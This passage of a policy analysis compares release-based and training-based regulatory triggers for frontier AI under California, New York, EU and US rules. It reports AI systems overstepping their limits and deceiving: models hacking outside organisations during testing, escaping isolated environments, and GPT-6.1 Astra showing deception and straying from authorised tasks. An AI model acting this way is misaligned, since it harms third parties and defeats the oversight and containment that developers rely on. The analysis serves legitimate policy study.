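Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is convincing. A company has to determine whether a model was deceptive, and how much the risk has risen, before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help officials find this out. They also point out that a report could meet the legal minimum with little more than a date and a short summary.

OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework may matter more than the reporting duty. If the framework required staff to stop a test after an alert like the one in June, California could seek a penalty against OpenAI for letting the test continue. If the staff on duty were allowed to decide whether to stop, there may have been no violation.

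SB 1047 would have come closer to requiring a report, because it covered a model's unrequested behaviour even without proof of deception. But the behaviour still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August 2026, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). One set of questions concerned safety and security, and another copyright and transparency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients.

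It is uncertain whether the August requests went to OpenAI. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. His more cautious account fits better with what happened next.

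In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident, in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen's officials were asking providers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of the models' use, among other things.

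Even if the law on unreleased models stays unsettled, the Commission can fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because of the models they already sell in Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these requests as the first of three powers that increase in severity. OpenAI could refuse to discuss its internal model on the ground that the Act does not cover it, but it would risk a fine because that point of law is disputed. A company that had never released anything in Europe could refuse with more confidence.

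By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people Bloomberg interviewed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

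An investigation would face two legal obstacles. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers accidents during testing, and the Commission could not fine providers for breaching their duties until 2 August, after the Hugging Face incident. The duties had applied for a year by then, but OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the same weaknesses had continued into August, or that they also affected models on sale in Europe.

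### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It did not offer the model to the general public. This restricted release is the fourth outcome in the table.

The partners' work looks like deployment under SB 53 because they were using the model on their own software, and evaluating the model was at most a secondary purpose. If training Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by the time it gave them access. The model's training compute is not public, so it is unclear whether this duty applied. The system card Anthropic published with the announcement can serve as the transparency report.

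In Europe, Anthropic's duties depend on whether any partner received the model commercially for use in the EU. If even one did, Anthropic had all the duties of a provider on both readings. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology company's blog, describes the Commission as taking up the model under the rules on systemic risk. That is weak evidence, and questions from the Commission would not show that Anthropic accepted that it had placed the model on the market. It is not publicly known whether or when Anthropic notified the Commission of the model.

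None of these laws required Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos. SB 1047 would have prohibited even limited commercial use if the risk was unreasonable, but Anthropic could have argued that limiting access to a small group of security specialists made the risk acceptable. The federal government might have disagreed. Arnold and Llerena cite the official response to Mythos as an example of the federal government taking the lead when a model raises national security concerns.

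### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, which described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

SB 53 did not require a transparency report, because OpenAI never deployed the model. It also did not require OpenAI to announce or explain the cancellation. OpenAI still had to follow its framework, and if staff use the model, any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use belongs in the confidential summaries the company sends to California. It is not publicly known whether staff use it. Under SB 1047, bad enough test results would have ruled out ordinary internal use as well as release.

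OpenAI's duties in the EU depend on how it built the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from a new pre-training run above the threshold and OpenAI planned to sell it in Europe, the company should have notified the Commission well before the cancellation. Its other duties would be as uncertain as those for the finished and tested model in the table. Judging by its name, though, GPT-6.1 Astra may be a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra. If so, and if GPT-6 Astra is on the EU market, the Commission would regard both as the same model. OpenAI would then have to keep assessing and protecting the cancelled version, and the AI Office could ask for the test results that led the company to withhold it.

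## Arguments for early and late triggers

The main argument for early triggers is that a company that withholds a model usually has to tell governments less about it than a company that sells one, even if the withheld model is more capable. The main argument against them is that duties during training also apply to projects that will never harm anyone, and developers have to meet them before they know what they have built.

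### How long companies keep models to themselves

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes. More recently, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic had released none of them by 5 December, so it had kept the August model unreleased for at least three months. A similar chart that OpenAI published on 22 November also included an unreleased model from that month.

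A model can exist for months before anyone uses it for real work, so these dates are weaker evidence of internal use than the figure for GPT-4. But they show which models a release trigger would not cover. Anthropic's November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If release were the only trigger, Anthropic would have duties for Fable 5.2 but not for the stronger model.

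Companies spend part of the time before release on safety testing, so a law that pushed them to release models sooner would be a mistake. Lawmakers would do better to consider which duties should apply during that period.

### What can go wrong before release

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same capabilities whether or not the model has been released. The draft of California's SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 would have made any unauthorised copying of weights a reportable incident. The enacted version requires a report only if the copying leads to death or injury.

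Companies already guard their weights because the weights are very valuable, which is the usual reply to this argument. But a company considers only its own losses, and a stolen model may harm people outside the company. The risk of theft is a good argument for a security duty that starts with training, but not for a full risk assessment at that stage.

Testing can also cause harm. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to reporting cited by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had also escaped its closed environment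 and posted to the software site GitHub. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos had broken out of an isolated system too, though a researcher had challenged it to do so.

All three incidents happened while people were looking for dangerous abilities, which safety advocates want companies to do. A duty that made testing slow or legally risky could lead companies to test less. This is a strong objection to requiring approval for each test, but a weak one to requiring proper isolation and someone with the authority to stop a test that goes wrong.

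In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. His case is good on preparation, because SB 1047 required a shutdown capability before training, but weaker on reporting, because that bill also required reports only for incidents that increased the risk of critical harm.

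Internal use is the third danger, partly because there are no customers to notice problems. But this risk begins when staff start using the model, so a trigger at that point would address it without imposing any duties at the start of training. It would be hard, though, to decide when testing ends and use begins.

California's government now wants duties at every stage. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under these proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. They are not yet law, but they go further than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which did not require outside testing during training.

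### The case for waiting

Most models in development harm no one. Large developers train many models to compare methods, and abandon some of them. If developers had to file a new set of documents for every project, officials would spend much of their time reading about abandoned models.

A compute threshold answers much of this objection because it excludes small experiments, and an early duty can be light. The EU's notice requires little more than an estimate of training compute and an explanation of the method. Heavier duties could cost much more. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. For a model with a $300 million computing bill, 17% is more than $50 million, while €400,000 is trivial. Both estimates cover the whole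 Act, so neither is a good guide to the cost of duties before release.

A more serious problem is that developers are uncertain what a model will be able to do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. Early drafts of SB 1047 had this problem because they called for developers to judge a model's safety before it existed.

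The dilemma affects some duties more than others. Rules that prescribe particular safeguards may turn out to be wrong, whereas requiring notice or good test records gives officials the evidence they lack. Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds as a first filter and let the evaluations that follow help determine the safeguards. But officials may then learn something alarming and be unable to act on it, because no law now in force gives a regulator a clear power to stop a training run.

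Supporters of late triggers can also point out that a release is much easier to observe than a training run inside a company's own data centre. On launch day, anyone can check whether the developer has published its transparency report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what is happening inside frontier AI companies. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute needed to train its models. If outside estimates are unreliable, a regulator cannot rely on them to detect an unreported run.

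A government could get better information from the companies that rent out computing power. SB 1047 would have placed duties on these companies, but CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. This would let outsiders check a run while it was happening, but the plan is voluntary, and companies inclined to hide a run are less likely than others to copy it.

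The last objection is that early duties burden research. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the burden falls on a few rich companies, not on universities. But some of those companies' most useful safety work involves training models with deliberate flaws or studying models they will never sell. A legislature could apply only notice and security duties to this work, but it would have to distinguish research from product development, and the EU has found that distinction hard to define.

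### What Anthropic's compute figures do to the thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer. This is a problem for the American laws, whose 10^26 threshold was supposed to identify the most capable models.

Suppose a company trains such a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it in California and Europe.

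| Law | Result for the model |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered, whatever it cost |
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws from January 2027 | Not a frontier model, so no transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission, assess the model and protect it |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Possibly selected for voluntary review, depending on its benchmark results |

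Anthropic may still be a frontier developer in California because of another model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic must publish a framework, but California does not require the framework to cover its smaller models.

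backslashN reports Anthropic's clarification that its figure already includes reinforcement learning, so California's cumulative count, which includes later training, still leaves these models below 10^26.

Cumulative counting can still matter when a company develops several models from one base. Suppose the base takes 5 × 10^25 operations and the company then does four rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 1.5 × 10^25. If each round starts from the previous version, the fourth version totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. If each round starts from the base instead, the company does the same amount of training, but every version totals 6.5 × 10^25 and none is covered.

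The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower and may cover all of these versions, but Anthropic has given only an upper limit, and "far fewer" than 10^26 could in some cases mean fewer than 10^25. A model below the EU threshold would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider would still have the basic duties that apply to general-purpose models on the EU market, and the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk if it proved unusually capable.

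A lower threshold is the obvious remedy for the American laws, but it would cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected a threshold like the EU's to cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But Anthropic's figures show that a model can reach the frontier with less compute than legislators assumed, so a regulator that raised the threshold to keep the numbers manageable would miss more of these efficient models.

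According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must send the legislature its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic released its figures. The department can only recommend a new threshold, so the current one of 10^26 will remain until the legislature changes it.

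Pretraining loss is one possible alternative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to set shared limits on the pace of development. It would suit an early trigger better than benchmarks do, because a developer can forecast it before training and measure it on saved copies of the model during the run. But Kaplan argues that it is easy to game and does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would encourage companies to move more training into that later stage. Loss might work alongside a compute threshold, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

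### How companies could avoid each trigger

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They describe three ways to do it under the AI Act:

- **Staying outside the law's scope.** When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not meet the legal definition.
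- **Qualifying for an exemption.** Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
- **Landing in a lighter category.** Chrysler designed a car so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules.

The same methods could work against both kinds of trigger.

| Method | Against a release trigger | Against a training trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Staying outside the scope | Use the model only internally, or block European users | Train somewhere else, or stop just below the threshold |
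| Qualifying for an exemption | Describe paying customers as evaluators | Describe a commercial model as scientific research |
| Landing in a lighter category | Sell a small model distilled from a large one that stays in-house | Return to the same base for each new version |

These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act when they wrote in 2025, so they relied on examples from other industries. Since then, companies have withheld models and trained powerful ones with fewer than 10^26 operations, but neither is good evidence of avoidance. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results, and Anthropic had a reason to train efficiently because computing is expensive. By Yew and colleagues' definition, keeping a dangerous model off the market is not avoision, because it serves the law's purpose.

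A release trigger does give companies an incentive to withhold models, but for most models the incentive is weak. A company that expects to earn a billion dollars from a model will not give that up to save a few million on compliance. The incentive is stronger for a model that is worth nearly as much inside the company as outside it, such as one that can do much of the work on its successor. The company loses little by delaying the release, and in the meantime it avoids publishing what the model can do. Safety researchers worry most about the internal use of these same models.

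Whether a developer can avoid a training trigger by splitting training into separate runs depends on how the law counts. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have allowed this by considering each run separately. California's SB 53 counts training cumulatively, which prevents it if the second run continues training the same model. SB 1047 fell between the two. The text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* has a separate test for fine-tuning a model that is already covered, but it does not state, as SB 53 does, that later training counts toward the first threshold. A developer that finished its main run at 9 × 10^25 operations could have argued that the rest did not count.

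Moving a training run elsewhere helps a company avoid regulation mainly if it also withholds the model. The New York and Illinois laws apply to a company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so a company that moved its engineers to Texas would still be covered once it offered the model to New Yorkers. The EU's rules work the same way. A government that relied only on a training trigger would have little power over foreign developers, whereas access to its market gives them a reason to comply.

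### Regulating the company instead of the model

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers rather than particular models, which avoids several of these problems. A company could not escape its duties by splitting a training run, returning to an earlier base model or training more efficiently, because those duties would not depend on the compute used for any one model. They would also continue while the company withheld a model from release. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, according to the list of contributors in *Trust but Verify*, and such a law would cover that company.

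SB 53 is only partly company-based. A company comes under the law by training one very large model, and its framework then has to cover only models of that size. Under a fully company-based law, Anthropic's framework would have to cover any model that posed a catastrophic risk, including those it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That would be an improvement, and legislators would not have to guess the right threshold every year.

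The proposal does not settle which companies to cover. A test based on annual spending on AI research would include well-funded newcomers that a revenue test misses, but spending is easier to disguise than revenue, because a company can record the same computing bill as research or as the cost of serving customers. Neither test would cover a small firm that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks.

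A large company might also pay an independent start-up to do its riskiest training. California counts the revenue of affiliates, which covers ordinary subsidiaries but perhaps not a start-up that the company funds without controlling.

The proposal also does not settle when a company has to act. Under a general duty to manage risk, engineers would not know whether they must test a new model before letting it write code on the company's servers or only before selling it. A legislature would have to set that date or let each company choose one in its framework, as California does for internal use. Officials would still need information about individual models. If they had read only Anthropic's general framework, they would not know that its November model was much more capable than anything it had released.
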